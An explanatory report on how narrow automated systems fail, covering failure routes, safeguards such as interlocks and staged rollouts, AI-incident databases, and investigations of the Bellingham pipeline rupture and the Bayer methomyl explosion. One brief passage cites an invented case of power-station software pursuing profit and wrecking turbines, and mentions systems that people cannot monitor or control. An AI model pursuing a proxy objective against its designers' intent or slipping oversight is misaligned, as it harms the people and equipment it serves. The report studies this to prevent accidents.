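# How Narrow Automated Systems Fail in Chemical Plants, Nuclear Plants, Finance and Self-Driving Cars

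## What narrow automated systems are and how they fail

A narrow automated system is a machine or program that does one bounded job. Examples include a thermostat, the program that splits a large share order among several stock exchanges, the computers that run a reactor's pumps, and the hardware and software that control a driverless taxi. "Narrow" refers only to the task. A controller that operates a single valve can still poison a town if the valve is on a chlorine tank.

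### Programmed rules and learned models

Some narrow systems follow rules that engineers wrote, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a set limit. Others contain a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on data. To build a spam filter, for example, people label emails as spam or not spam, a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the model then sorts unlabelled emails. Engineers didn't write the filter's rule for spam, so they can't look it up when the filter makes a mistake. Many products combine the two approaches. A self-driving car typically uses learned models to recognise cyclists and handwritten code for many other tasks.

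European law draws roughly this line. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act but are not binding, exclude any system that runs solely on rules people defined. However, they count some handwritten systems as AI, such as early medical expert systems, in which a reasoning program draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms using doctors' knowledge entered by hand. An ordinary plant controller still falls outside the definition.

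Most of the older accidents described below therefore involve programmed control rather than what people now call AI. The Bellingham pipeline, the Bayer chemical plant, the Browns Ferry and Hatch reactors, and the broker Knight Capital all relied on rules that people had written.

Researchers on AI accidents study such failures anyway. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show how competitive pressure affects testing, though it acknowledges that the aircraft has no machine learning in it. The pressure acts on managers, whatever kind of code they are shipping. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, draws heavily on aviation and the military, where the consequences of failure are so serious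 that people have long studied how humans and machines work together. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the example of welding robots, which factories surround with layers of protection because the arm could injure someone, even though the control program is simple.

That reasoning is stronger for everything around the deciding component, such as the valve, the off switch and the way a company releases new versions, than for the inside of a learned model. As Arnold and Toner note, engineers could often validate older automation by exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis, but a modern model has far too many possible inputs for that.

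### Sense, decide, act

All of these systems run the same loop. They measure current conditions, compute a response, carry it out, and measure again.

In a plant, the loop belongs to the control system, meaning the computers that read the sensors and operate the valves, pumps and alarms. Take a tank that should stay half full. A sensor reads the level, and the controller subtracts the reading from the target to get an error, $e(t)$. Many controllers then compute

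$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

where $u(t)$ sets how far the inlet valve opens. The three terms respond to the error now, the error that has built up so far, and the speed at which the error is changing. Engineers pick the constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. This is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), and it is about as far from a chatbot as automation gets.

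An order router at a brokerage receives customers' orders and the prices and quantities on offer at each exchange. It splits large orders into smaller ones, selects an exchange for each, and sends them. As trades are reported complete, the router subtracts the quantities traded from the amount left to buy or sell. It should stop when that amount reaches zero. This loop can take less than a millisecond, so a router with the wrong remaining amount can send a great many orders before anyone notices.

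Engineers commonly divide the work of an automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver) into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and the car steers and brakes accordingly. An error in one stage carries into the next. If perception mislabels an object, the forecast of its movement is wrong too, and planning can choose a path that fits the mistaken forecast but not the actual street.

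Williams and Yampolskiy observe that an analyst could end the loop at any of several points in a chemical plant. The output could be the software signal, the current leaving the controller, the movement of the valve, the flow of liquid or the reaction further down the pipe. Each choice reveals different dangers, so they advise repeating the analysis for several outputs.

They also list what helps a human operator step in: the delay between output and effect, how visible the system's state is, how closely anyone is watching, and whether the operator can correct a problem after seeing it. An assembly line has at least a few seconds between steps, but automated share trading can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before its operators notice anything.

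### Three routes to failure

A system has a design flaw when it does what its builders specified, but the specification is wrong or leaves something out. MITRE gives the example of Uber's self-driving car, whose programming accounted for pedestrians in or near a crosswalk but not for jaywalkers.

A system can fail because a company deploys it without the checks that would have exposed its faults. According to Arnold and Toner, the 737 MAX was developed, tested and certified under extreme time pressure, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people.

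A mismatched update is a change that leaves one part of a system incompatible with other parts, machines or data. In 2012, for example, Knight Capital installed new trading code on its servers but missed one. Each piece may pass its own tests because the fault is in how the pieces work together.

Real accidents often happen in more than one of these ways, and rushed testing is a common reason that design flaws go undetected. The labels are still useful because different kinds of failure need different fixes. For example, if a specification omits jaywalkers, better testing against that specification won't correct the omission.

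A latent fault is a defect that does no harm until a later change or an unusual input triggers it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a related problem that control engineers met in the 1970s and 1980s with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own coefficients as they run. During long steady periods, the incoming signal varied too little to determine the coefficients, so they drifted without anyone noticing. Months of smooth running were therefore little evidence that the controller was working properly. Eventually the controller would burst into oscillation, which supplied the varied signal it needed to correct its coefficients, and the plant settled down again.

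A regression is a fault that a new software version introduces into behaviour that used to work. The standard defence is to keep the old tests and run all of them on every new version, including tests for features that nobody meant to change.

The remaining terms name safeguards. An interlock blocks an action until set conditions are met. For example, a microwave oven has an interlock that keeps it from starting while the door is open. An independent stop can halt a system without relying on the component that has failed. Arnold and Toner describe an invented case that shows why a plant needs both. A chemical company trains a model to tell from sensor data when it is safe to open the plant's exhaust vents. A windstorm disrupts several sensors, the readings stay at "safe", and an unscheduled production run sends chlorine out of the open vents towards the city. The model was working as an interlock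 of sorts, but its only source of information was the damaged sensors. A separate chlorine detector with its own power and its own means of closing the vents would have been an independent stop. Nuclear plants apply this principle by keeping the equipment that scrams a reactor, or shuts it down rapidly, separate from the equipment that runs it from day to day.

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several supposedly separate components at once. According to MITRE, many commercial aircraft guard against this with three independent flight computers, each containing three processors from different manufacturers. Three identical computers would protect against a broken wire in one of them, but not against a mistake in their shared design.

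A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of machines and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Arnold and Toner give another invented example, this time of a company that skips this step. A robotaxi company teaches its cars to brake for human faces, tests the feature by having engineers step in front of moving cars, and sends the update to its whole fleet. Buses in several cities are carrying posters of Bruce Springsteen, and the taxis brake for his face, causing thousands of collisions. If the company had updated fifty cars first, it would have had only a few minor collisions and some puzzling log entries.

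A rollback returns a system to its previous version. It works quickly when the old version is still compatible with everything around it. If other parts have changed since then, the rollback itself creates a mismatch, and operators rolling back in a hurry may not know whether this is the case. For systems that are hard to correct or take offline, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend maintaining a backup that does not use AI.

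### How researchers class these failures

None of the published schemes uses exactly these three routes. Arnold and Toner sort failures by what goes wrong in the machine's relation to its task. In a failure of robustness, unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system's objective differs subtly from what its designers wanted. Their invented example is power-station software that optimizes for profit during a heat wave and wrecks the turbines because its algorithm doesn't account for wear. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Specification failures correspond closely to design flaws. The scheme has no separate category for mismatched updates, and the robotaxi story falls under robustness.

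The brief also lists conditions that make accidents more likely or worse: competitive pressure, complexity, speed beyond human reaction, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of one system running at once. Its scenarios are fictional, though mostly modelled on real incidents, so the brief is useful for classifying failures but not for counting them.

CSET's later study, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), identifies six mechanisms from more than 200 reviewed entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses that relies on press reports. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failure, failure of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as intended but does damage because of where it is used. An Arkansas program that set home-care hours for disabled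 people is a case of AI failure. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries, and nobody corrected it until a lawsuit forced an inspection. Chicago's gunshot detectors are an example of integration harm. They sent police out about 70 times a day, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911.

Hoffmann checked the scheme against a random sample of 200 entries and linked 89 of them to AI failure, the largest group. She reads such failures as a sign that testing and risk management are either not yet good enough or not properly carried out, which groups design flaws with hurried deployment. She also concludes that harm so far correlates only weakly with how capable a model is, because single-purpose systems appear so often. She supports this with examples, not a computed correlation. The examples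 are enough to establish that narrow systems do serious harm, but probably not enough to rank them against general ones.

Williams and Yampolskiy classify systems before anything has gone wrong. Besides the four factors that govern human intervention, they estimate the worst damage an adversary could do with the system's controls. They grade how tightly the parts connect ("coupling") and how hard their interactions are to follow, and combine the two grades into a risk of accident. They use the energy in the system, and the gap between how widely people use the technology and how well they understand it, to estimate how severe and widespread the damage could be. They rate autonomy separately, on a scale from 0 to 3. PID controllers and if-statements are at level 0, where they say a program surprises people only through software bugs, though such bugs include many kinds of failure.

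The scheme leads to concrete advice, such as using conventional safeguards wherever the potential damage is high, but its numbers are rough judgements. For example, Williams and Yampolskiy put the worst a robot vacuum cleaner could do at a few hundred dollars of damage, but in a footnote they report that a similar machine caught the hair of a woman asleep on her floor and paramedics had to free her.

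### What incident databases can show

Williams and Yampolskiy found 92 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2021. By 13 October 2025 it held 1,200, with 5,300 reports attached, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). It would be a mistake to conclude that AI had become thirteen times as dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count runs together, and their point fits in one line:

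$$N = r \times E \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded harms, $E$ is exposure (how much people use the systems), $h$ is the harm per unit of use, and $r$ is the share of harms that anyone reports. If use doubles and journalists report twice the share of harms, $N$ quadruples even though each use is as safe as before. Calculating a rate requires an estimate of $E$, which nobody publishes for most kinds of AI harm.

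A single database entry can also represent many harms. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries represented two harms, while the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025, because some entries cover a whole population. Mengesha and colleagues treat such figures as minimums.

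Press coverage largely determines which incidents enter the databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, lists among its limitations that the databases miss unreported events and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Hoffmann adds that they favour incidents that attract attention. For anyone interested in safeguards, the worst gap is that an interlock that works rarely makes the news. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, the sources for 390 of 487 records don't report how the safeguards performed. Such databases can show that a type of failure happens and how it happens, but not how likely it is or what share of failures a given safeguard catches.

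Compulsory reporting would help, but Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing reporting requirements as narrow. The EU's AI Act requires reports but doesn't require anyone to pool or publish them, and the laws in California and New York cover only a handful of frontier developers. The aviation and nuclear power industries have monitored incidents systematically for far longer.

The cases below were chosen because each is documented by an official investigation, a regulator's filing or a detailed account from the operator. Cases with thinner records are identified as such. Choosing cases this way favours failures large enough to attract an investigator, in industries that have investigators, and leaves out nearly all the occasions when a safeguard worked. The cases can show in detail how a narrow system fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

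## The Bellingham pipeline rupture of 1999 and database work on a live control system

On 10 June 1999, a 16-inch gasoline pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington. About 237,000 gallons escaped into two creeks, one of which runs through a public park. An hour and a half later, the gasoline caught fire and burned along about a mile and a half of water. Two ten-year-old boys died of their burns. An 18-year-old man drowned, probably after passing out from the fumes. Eight other people had minor injuries.

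The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002). The NTSB, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named five causes. One was that the Olympic Pipe Line Company did database work on its control system while that system was running the pipeline.

### What the computers did

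Olympic ran about 400 miles of pipeline from a control room in Renton, near Seattle. It used a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the usual kind of control system for large pipelines. Every 3 to 7 seconds, a central computer collected readings from instruments along the line. It displayed them, raised an alarm if one passed a preset limit, and relayed commands from the controllers, the employees who operated the pumps and valves from their screens.

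Olympic had two central computers with identical configurations. One ran the pipeline while the other served as a backup, and they swapped roles every week. The primary computer copied every database change to the backup so that the backup could take over with current data, but this copying would also spread a bad record to both machines.

The system administrator that day was a pipeline controller on temporary assignment, with no formal training in the control software. Shortly before 3 p.m., working on the primary computer, he began adding two records to the historical database to hold pump vibration readings. Nobody had tested the records offline, and Olympic set up a separate computer for such tests only after the accident. The software allowed people to add records while it was running, but all of Olympic's operators shared one login with full administrator rights, so a database job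 could take processing power away from pipeline control.

### From the first errors to the fire

Fuel flowed south from Cherry Point and Ferndale, past Bellingham, to a new terminal at Bayview, and then through pumping stations at Allen and Woodinville to Renton. Most of the times below come from the control system's log.

| Time (p.m.) | Minutes from rupture | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3:10 | −18 | Errors about the historical database appear in the computer's log. The administrator rechecks his records, finds nothing wrong and leaves the control center. |
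| 3:17 | −11 | The controller ends a delivery in order to switch to another customer. Pressure begins to build. |
| 3:19 | −9 | His command to start a second pump at Woodinville fails. |
| 3:23 | −5 | A pump at Bayview shuts down without a command. At the controller's request, an electrician shuts down a pump at Allen by hand. |
| 3:25 | −3 | The Bayview terminal shuts down, and the valve at its inlet begins to close. |
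| 3:28 | 0 | The pipe ruptures as the backup computer takes over. |
| 3:48 | +20 | The control system returns to normal. |
| 4:11 | +43 | The controller reopens the Bayview valve, and restarts pumps a few minutes later. |
| 4:29 | +61 | The leak-detection program issues an alert. |
| 4:34 | +66 | Valves on the line finish closing and isolate the break. |
| 5:02 | +94 | The gasoline ignites. |

The controllers lost up-to-date information about the pipeline in stages. Until 3:19 the computer collected readings about every 3 seconds. The interval then grew to about 30 seconds, and two minutes later to more than 400 seconds. A reading could therefore be almost seven minutes old, while the surge that broke the pipe took about one minute.

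The controllers lost command of the pipeline during a change of delivery, when pressure normally rose. They usually responded by starting the second pump at Woodinville, which drew fuel away. The Woodinville station was unstaffed, so when the command to start the pump failed, nobody could quickly start it by hand.

Bayview's own protective equipment still worked, because it didn't need the central computer. The terminal's pipes could take 740 pounds per square inch (psi), and the inlet valve was set to close automatically if the pressure inside reached 700. It closed, which protected the terminal, but fuel was still arriving from the north. The pressure just upstream of the valve jumped from 215 psi to 1,494 in about a minute, and the pipe broke some 23 miles upstream.

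The administrator tried to delete his new records from the backup computer before bringing it into service, but it never ran properly, and he went back to the rebooted primary. The control-room supervisor then deleted the new records, and the system recovered within minutes. One fault had apparently disabled both computers, a common-cause failure.

The inlet valve had closed many times without harm, and the controller had no readily available information showing that this time was different. With his supervisor's approval, he restarted the line, which pumped more gasoline into the broken pipe. The leak-detection program ran on its own computer but relied on data from the control system, and it needed at least 15 minutes of data to analyse anything. About 90 seconds after the program issued an alert, the controller started another pump. He shut the line down only around the time an Olympic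 employee, on his way home, phoned to report a smell of gasoline. Residents had been calling 911 since 4:24. Olympic estimated that the restart released 1,890 of the 5,638 barrels lost, about a third.

### Why the pipe broke at a permitted pressure

According to hydraulic modelling that Olympic commissioned, the pressure at the break reached about 1,433 psi. The limit there was 1,440, so the pipe should have held. A standard formula gives the pressure at which a sound pipe begins to stretch permanently:

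$$P = \frac{2St}{D} = \frac{2 \times 52{,}000 \times 0.312}{16} = 2{,}028 \text{ psi}$$

Here $S$ is the steel's specified minimum strength in psi, $t$ is the wall thickness in inches and $D$ is the pipe's diameter in inches. The rupture began at a gouge that had reduced the wall to between 0.24 and 0.25 inch. Even with a thickness of 0.24 inch, the formula gives 1,560 psi, which is more than the highest pressure in the pipe that day, so thinning alone doesn't explain the break. A gouge is more dangerous than corrosion of the same depth because its sharp edge concentrates stress.

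The NTSB counted 33 gouges in the section of pipe it examined. The gouge where the break began contained traces of the kind of steel used for excavator teeth. The NTSB concluded that a contractor, IMCO General Construction, had damaged the pipe in 1994 while working on the city's water treatment plant. At least four times, IMCO had dug close to the pipe without Olympic's knowledge or without an Olympic employee present. Olympic's inspectors visited the site but didn't routinely check the construction drawings.

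Olympic later had good evidence of the damage. In 1991, an inspection from inside the pipe had found nothing at this spot. In 1996, another inspection reported a 23% loss of wall thickness about 11 feet from the eventual break, and a possible wrinkle close to it. In 1997, a different type of tool found a sharp dent where the wrinkle was. The engineering code that Olympic used required repair of any gouge deeper than 12.5% of the wall, but the employee who assessed the results applied a formula meant for corrosion and judged the risk minimal. Olympic planned to dig, found the ground too wet, and then dropped the plan. The employee told investigators he had probably forgotten by then that the 1991 inspection had found nothing there.

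### The relief valve and the 41 closures

Bayview had a relief valve that should have diverted fuel into a tank before the inlet valve needed to close. The manufacturer misread the order and supplied a low-pressure version, set to open at 100 psi. Olympic's staff noticed when they first filled the line in December 1998. Without consulting the manufacturer's literature, they changed a spring and raised the setting to 700 psi. The valve also needed a different piston and cover, and without them the new setting squeezed the spring so tightly that the valve couldn't open reliably. In laboratory tests after the accident, it stayed shut at nearly 800 psi.

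A mechanic had tested the valve several times and believed it worked. His test applied pressure only to the pilot, a small valve that triggers the main one, and the pilot moved enough to pass. Federal rules required Olympic to test safety devices under conditions close to real operation before using the new station. Olympic maintained that its method was common in the industry and met the rules, but the NTSB listed the lack of such a test among the causes.

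Between December and the rupture, the inlet valve closed 41 times because of high pressure inside the terminal. Pressure in the pipeline behind it exceeded 1,000 psi 13 of those times. The closures were strong evidence that the relief valve wasn't working properly. Olympic didn't record them as abnormal because the inlet valve was closing as designed, so federal inspectors who visited in March 1999 had no record of the problem. In May a mechanic lowered the relief valve's setting to 650 psi, and the inlet valve closed six more times before the rupture.

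### Would a responsive control system have prevented the rupture?

The NTSB concluded that the controller probably could have prevented the rupture if the computers had been working. In the previous six months, controllers with working computers had kept the pressure below the breaking point every time the inlet valve closed. The highest earlier peak beside the valve was 1,339 psi, compared with about 1,500 psi on the day of the rupture. The break also showed no sign of fatigue cracking, so there is little reason to think the pipe was about to fail anyway.

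The controller would have had more than one chance to act. If the administrator had reported the errors at 3:10, the controller might have postponed the switch between customers. If the second Woodinville pump had been running, the pressure would probably have eased and the delivery continued as usual. Even if the inlet valve had closed, he might have slowed the flow enough to reduce the surge.

However, the earlier peak of 1,339 psi occurred while the computers were working and was only about 160 psi below the fatal one. Olympic had no plan to dig up the damaged section. A responsive system would probably have prevented the rupture on 10 June, but a somewhat larger surge could still have broken the pipe on another day. In slides on the accident, MITRE (2007) calls the unresponsive system the "proximate cause" of the rupture. The NTSB did not go that far. It listed the unresponsive system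 with four other causes and found that an undamaged pipe would likely have survived even with the computers frozen.

Working computers could also have reduced the spill. Right after the break, the pressure upstream of Bayview fell from 1,494 to 230 psi, the clearest sign of a rupture. That reading was on the backup computer, and the controller probably couldn't have seen it until about 4:04. Even then he would have had to build his own display, because Olympic hadn't finished its screens for Bayview. If he had looked at the pressure trend, he might not have restarted the line.

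### What nobody could establish about the slowdown

The NTSB judged, on circumstantial evidence, that the database work "likely" caused the slowdown. The trouble began within minutes after the records were entered and ended after the supervisor deleted them, and the system had no history of similar failures. The administrator also said that, during the deletion, he saw a typing error in the records that hadn't been there when he created them.

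The NTSB couldn't identify the mechanism. Olympic, its managing company and the software vendor checked the program and repeatedly entered deliberately faulty records, but they couldn't reproduce the failure. The original records no longer existed. Twenty log files were missing, including one that covered the slowdown on the backup computer, and none of the employees interviewed could explain why. The controller and his supervisor declined to talk because of a criminal investigation. The *Bellingham, Washington, Control System Cyber Security Case Study*, written under a contract with the US standards institute NIST, treats even the administrator's activity as open to question, although he had described it to the NTSB himself.

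The computers may also have had too little spare capacity. They normally ran at 75 to 80% of capacity. According to Seattle Weekly, the federal Office of Pipeline Safety warned other operators a month after the accident about a database error and "inadequate reserve capacity" at Olympic. The NTSB later couldn't determine whether capacity had played any part.

This uncertainty slightly weakens the argument for offline testing. If engineers couldn't trigger the fault on purpose after the accident, a test beforehand might also have missed it, and the NTSB says only that such a test "may" have caught the errors. A backup that received updates after a delay would have been a useful second defence, since Olympic could have switched to a database that didn't yet contain the new records.

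### The recommendations and the rules today

The NTSB recommended that the federal pipeline regulator give operators specific procedures for testing relief valves. It also recommended that the regulator issue a non-binding bulletin advising operators to develop and test control-system changes on a separate offline computer.

Ten years after the accident, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which had by then taken over pipeline regulation, issued binding rules for control rooms in *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009). An amendment (PHMSA, 2011) moved several of the deadlines up to August 2012.

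The federal rule *Control room management*, as in force in the eCFR on 6 August 2026, addresses much of what went wrong in Renton. Operators of liquid pipelines must test any backup control system and their plan for running the pipeline manually at least once a year. They must check displays against field equipment after safety-related changes, and train controllers to respond to several abnormal conditions at once. After a reportable accident, they must review whether control-room actions contributed and correct any related deficiencies, including those in relief devices and the control system's configuration. The last amendment, in 2017, added joint exercises for controllers and the people who work with them.

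The rule's text doesn't require anyone to test a database or software change offline. Its section on managing changes covers coordination between the control room, managers and field staff, and refers to an industry standard for further requirements. The annual backup test would probably not have exposed Olympic's weakness, since Olympic already switched computers every week. Its backup failed because it held the same new records as the primary.

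Regulators addressed the neglected inspection results separately. After the accident, they required operators to schedule evaluation and repair of any dent on the top of a pipe within 60 days, which would have covered the damage at Bellingham. Those criteria may change under PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2026), a proposal published in July that would sort defects by urgency. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, operators of liquid pipelines would have to repair "immediate" defects on discovery and "near-term" ones within a year.

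## The Bayer CropScience explosion of 2008 and a hurried restart with new controls

In the summer of 2008, Bayer CropScience, the pesticide business of the German company Bayer, replaced the whole control system of a pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, during a planned shutdown. This was a much bigger change than the one that began Olympic's trouble, a small database change on a running system. On the night of 28 August, during the first restart, a vessel in the unit exploded. Two employees who had gone to find out why its pressure was rising died, one at the scene and the other 41 days later. Eight other people, six of them firefighters, reported symptoms of chemical exposure. The fire burned for more than four hours, and officials told about 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

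The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). The Board is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but doesn't issue fines. It attributed the explosion to departures from the written start-up procedure, including bypassed safety devices, and to poor checking of the new controls and poor training on them.

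### Why the vessel had to be full and hot

The unit made methomyl, an insecticide that Bayer also used to make another insecticide, Larvin. The methomyl formed in a solvent and crystallised when hexane was added. Centrifuges separated the crystals, and the leftover liquid went to a still, which recovered most of the solvent. This left a flammable waste at the bottom of the still that typically contained about 22% methomyl.

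Bayer burned this waste in the plant's boilers, but first it had to reduce the methomyl to about 0.5%. It did so in the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel. Methomyl breaks down when it is hot, without needing any other chemical, and gives off gas and more heat. The process is safe if methomyl breaks down about as fast as it arrives. A simplified balance, which ignores the liquid leaving the vessel, shows why temperature matters so much:

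$$\frac{dm}{dt} = F - k(T)\,m$$

Here $m$ is the mass of methomyl in the vessel, $F$ is the rate at which methomyl enters, and $k(T)$ is the decomposition rate, which rises steeply with the temperature $T$. In a hot vessel $k$ is large, so $m$ settles at a small value, $F/k(T)$. In a cold vessel $k$ is close to zero, and methomyl accumulates for as long as the feed continues. If the liquid then warms up, all the accumulated methomyl starts to decompose. The heat this releases raises $T$ and therefore $k$, so the decomposition releases heat even faster.

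For this reason, operators had to fill the vessel partly with clean solvent and heat it to 135 °C before letting in any waste. The solvent diluted the methomyl, heated it quickly and absorbed the heat it gave off. A cooler removed excess heat, but it could remove enough only while the average methomyl concentration stayed below about 0.5%. The pressure-relief system was adequate only for concentrations below 2%, or about 280 pounds of methomyl. The original designers had concluded that no relief system could save the vessel if the concentration exceeded the design limit. After the accident, the Board estimated that the vessel had contained at least 40% methomyl.

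### The interlock and the weak heater

Interlocks in the control system kept the feed valve shut unless the vessel was hot enough, its pressure was low enough and its contents were circulating. Bayer classed the temperature and pressure conditions as safety interlocks, so bypassing them required a password that control-room operators weren't supposed to have.

The original design called for only 85 °C, but in early runs too little methomyl broke down at that temperature. Engineers raised the minimum to 135 °C and added a steam heater. According to more than one operator, the heater could reach only about 130 °C, so anyone who followed the procedure could wait indefinitely for the valve to unlock. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool. The incoming chemicals supplied the missing heat as they began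 to decompose.

The shortcut worked as long as the vessel already contained plenty of solvent that was nearly hot enough. However, the bypass switched off the temperature check, so the valve would also open when the vessel was empty and cold. If an engineer had approved a temporary limit, such as 125 °C, operators could have worked around the heater and the interlock would still have blocked the feed on 28 August.

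Operators could easily get past the password. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that supervisors at Institute commonly stayed logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass troublesome safeguards, whereas operators at Olympic had shared one login with full rights. During the August restart, operators at Institute used the supervisors' access to bypass a high-level trip on the centrifuges as well.

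The Board's statements conflict on whether managers knew that operators bypassed the interlocks. Its chairman told a House subcommittee that Bayer managers and engineers knew about the bypassing, and that managers had long known the heater was undersized (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2009). The final report says management was so far removed from the unit that it was unaware of the practice. But in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), published the same day as the final report, the investigations manager also said that managers knew about the bypassing. The accounts might refer to different levels of management, but the Board didn't explain the difference.

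Bayer had warnings before the 2008 explosion. In 1993, under a previous owner, another explosion in the methomyl unit killed one worker, and investigators recommended revising the procedures for bypassing interlocks during start-up. In 2005, a Bayer team analysed the unit's hazards, spending roughly two hours on each of 37 sections of the process. The team noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system, but it made no recommendation about access to it. It judged the risk of the vessel bursting acceptable because it assumed that operators would follow the procedure and leave the interlock on.

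### New screens, new numbers and little training

Bayer replaced a Honeywell control system with one from Siemens. It had made the same switch the year before in the neighbouring Larvin unit, which operators ran from the same control room. Operators helped to design the new displays for both units.

The Honeywell system displayed the process as lines of figures, like a spreadsheet, and operators typed commands and could change several settings at once. The Siemens system displayed diagrams of the equipment, and operators used a mouse to select and change one item at a time. This made entries clearer but much slower.

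Operators had five screens for the process and a sixth for alarms. Running some equipment took at least three of the five, and even a routine job such as starting a reaction meant moving between displays. They had asked for overview displays that showed more equipment on one screen, but these weren't ready for the restart.

The update also changed some units of measurement, so the displays no longer matched what the operators knew. The old system gave the level in a tank as a percentage, while the new one gave a total quantity. The solvent ratio, which determines whether methomyl crystallises, also appeared as a different number. Operators attached paper conversion sheets to the console, but they hadn't finished making them when the unit started. Nobody had told the operators what amounts to enter, and one of them said they were "pretty much guessing".

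For the Larvin unit's switch to the Siemens system, operators had attended four formal training sessions and practised on a simulator. A Bayer engineer and a contractor from the firm that configured the system had taught them. Managers decided that the methomyl unit didn't need the same programme because operators had already spent many hours on the Siemens system. Instead, they offered as much time at the new console as each operator chose to use. Working with Larvin had taught operators how the screens worked but not the new methomyl settings, and methomyl was a much harder process to control.

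Much of the checking was also unfinished:

- Engineers hadn't verified that all the controls and instruments worked.
- Staff couldn't finish calibrating some instruments because restrictions in the pipes kept the solvent flow too low.
- The automatic controls for the column that separates solvent from hexane needed tuning, and its temperature fluctuated.
- A contractor had bypassed the circulation interlock on the residue treater while installing the new system, and nobody had switched it back on.
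- A faulty relay shut down the centrifuges whenever operators tried to run both.

The written procedure was an unsigned draft with no instructions for the new controls. The whole document ran to more than 1,000 pages, and many operators said they didn't rely on it.

### From the restart to the explosion

Staff planned to begin making ingredients on Monday 25 August. By midweek the unit was producing methomyl, but the mixture had too much solvent and too little hexane, so the methomyl stayed dissolved. Someone had left out a valve on a line meant to add solvent drop by drop, and solvent flowed in continuously until staff found the mistake the day before the explosion. A broken cooling-water valve and the badly tuned column made the imbalance worse.

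When operators opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they assumed the reactor was making no methomyl. But laboratory tests of four samples taken over two days found up to 4.0% methomyl, eight times the limit, a sign that the methomyl was still in the liquid. Staff were busy with other faults and didn't review these results. As distillation removed solvent, the methomyl concentration in the waste rose to as much as 40%.

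The imbalance was also using up fresh solvent, so the operators wanted to quickly start the recovery equipment, whose last stage was the residue treater.

| Written procedure | What happened on 28 August |
|---|---|
| Fill the vessel to about 30% with clean solvent. | Staff skipped this step. They couldn't later explain who had decided to go ahead without it. |
| Start the pump and circulate the solvent. | An operator started the pump at 6:14 p.m., about 14 hours after the waste began to flow in. |
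| Heat the solvent to 135 °C. | Nobody heated the vessel before the waste went in. |
| Take a sample and confirm that it contains no more than 0.5% methomyl. | Nobody took a sample. |
| Set the feed valve to automatic. | An operator opened it by hand at about 4 a.m., with the temperature interlock bypassed. |

Waste entered at about 1.5 gallons a minute. The night crew didn't mention this at the 6 a.m. shift change, so the day shift's outside operator thought the vessel was out of service and didn't take the daily sample. A laboratory result showed far too much methomyl, but around the evening shift change the operator who should have passed it on was helping a colleague with another problem and forgot.

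When the pump started, the vessel held about 1,300 gallons at 60 to 65 °C. Operators added hot solvent until the vessel was about half full and set the temperature control to automatic. At 6:38 p.m. the temperature began to climb steadily, as it would in a normal start-up. A manual valve on the steam line was closed, although the control system indicated that steam was flowing through the heater. The heat was coming from the methomyl and from an unreacted ingredient that decomposes at a lower temperature.

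At 10:21 p.m. the control system began switching from heating to cooling. During the upgrade, someone had made an undocumented change to this part of the program, and the system shut the valves to both the heater and the cooler, and circulation stopped. Less than three minutes later the vessel had reached 141 °C and was heating by more than two degrees a minute.

A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25. The control-room operator suspected a blocked vent pipe because deposits had often blocked the one on the old vessel, but the new vessel had not been running long enough for its vent to clog. He sent a colleague to check, with a second to help, and then switched the system to full cooling. At 10:33 the vessel burst and tore loose from its foundations.

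### Production pressure and the review that let the restart proceed

Managers hadn't set a deadline for the restart, but Bayer was running low on the methomyl it needed for Larvin, and worldwide demand for Larvin had recently risen. In its 2011 announcement, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board said the start-up began prematurely because of pressure to resume production. The detailed findings support a milder account. Staff had no order to start before the unit was ready, but they understood how much the business needed methomyl and told investigators they looked forward to getting back to a normal routine.

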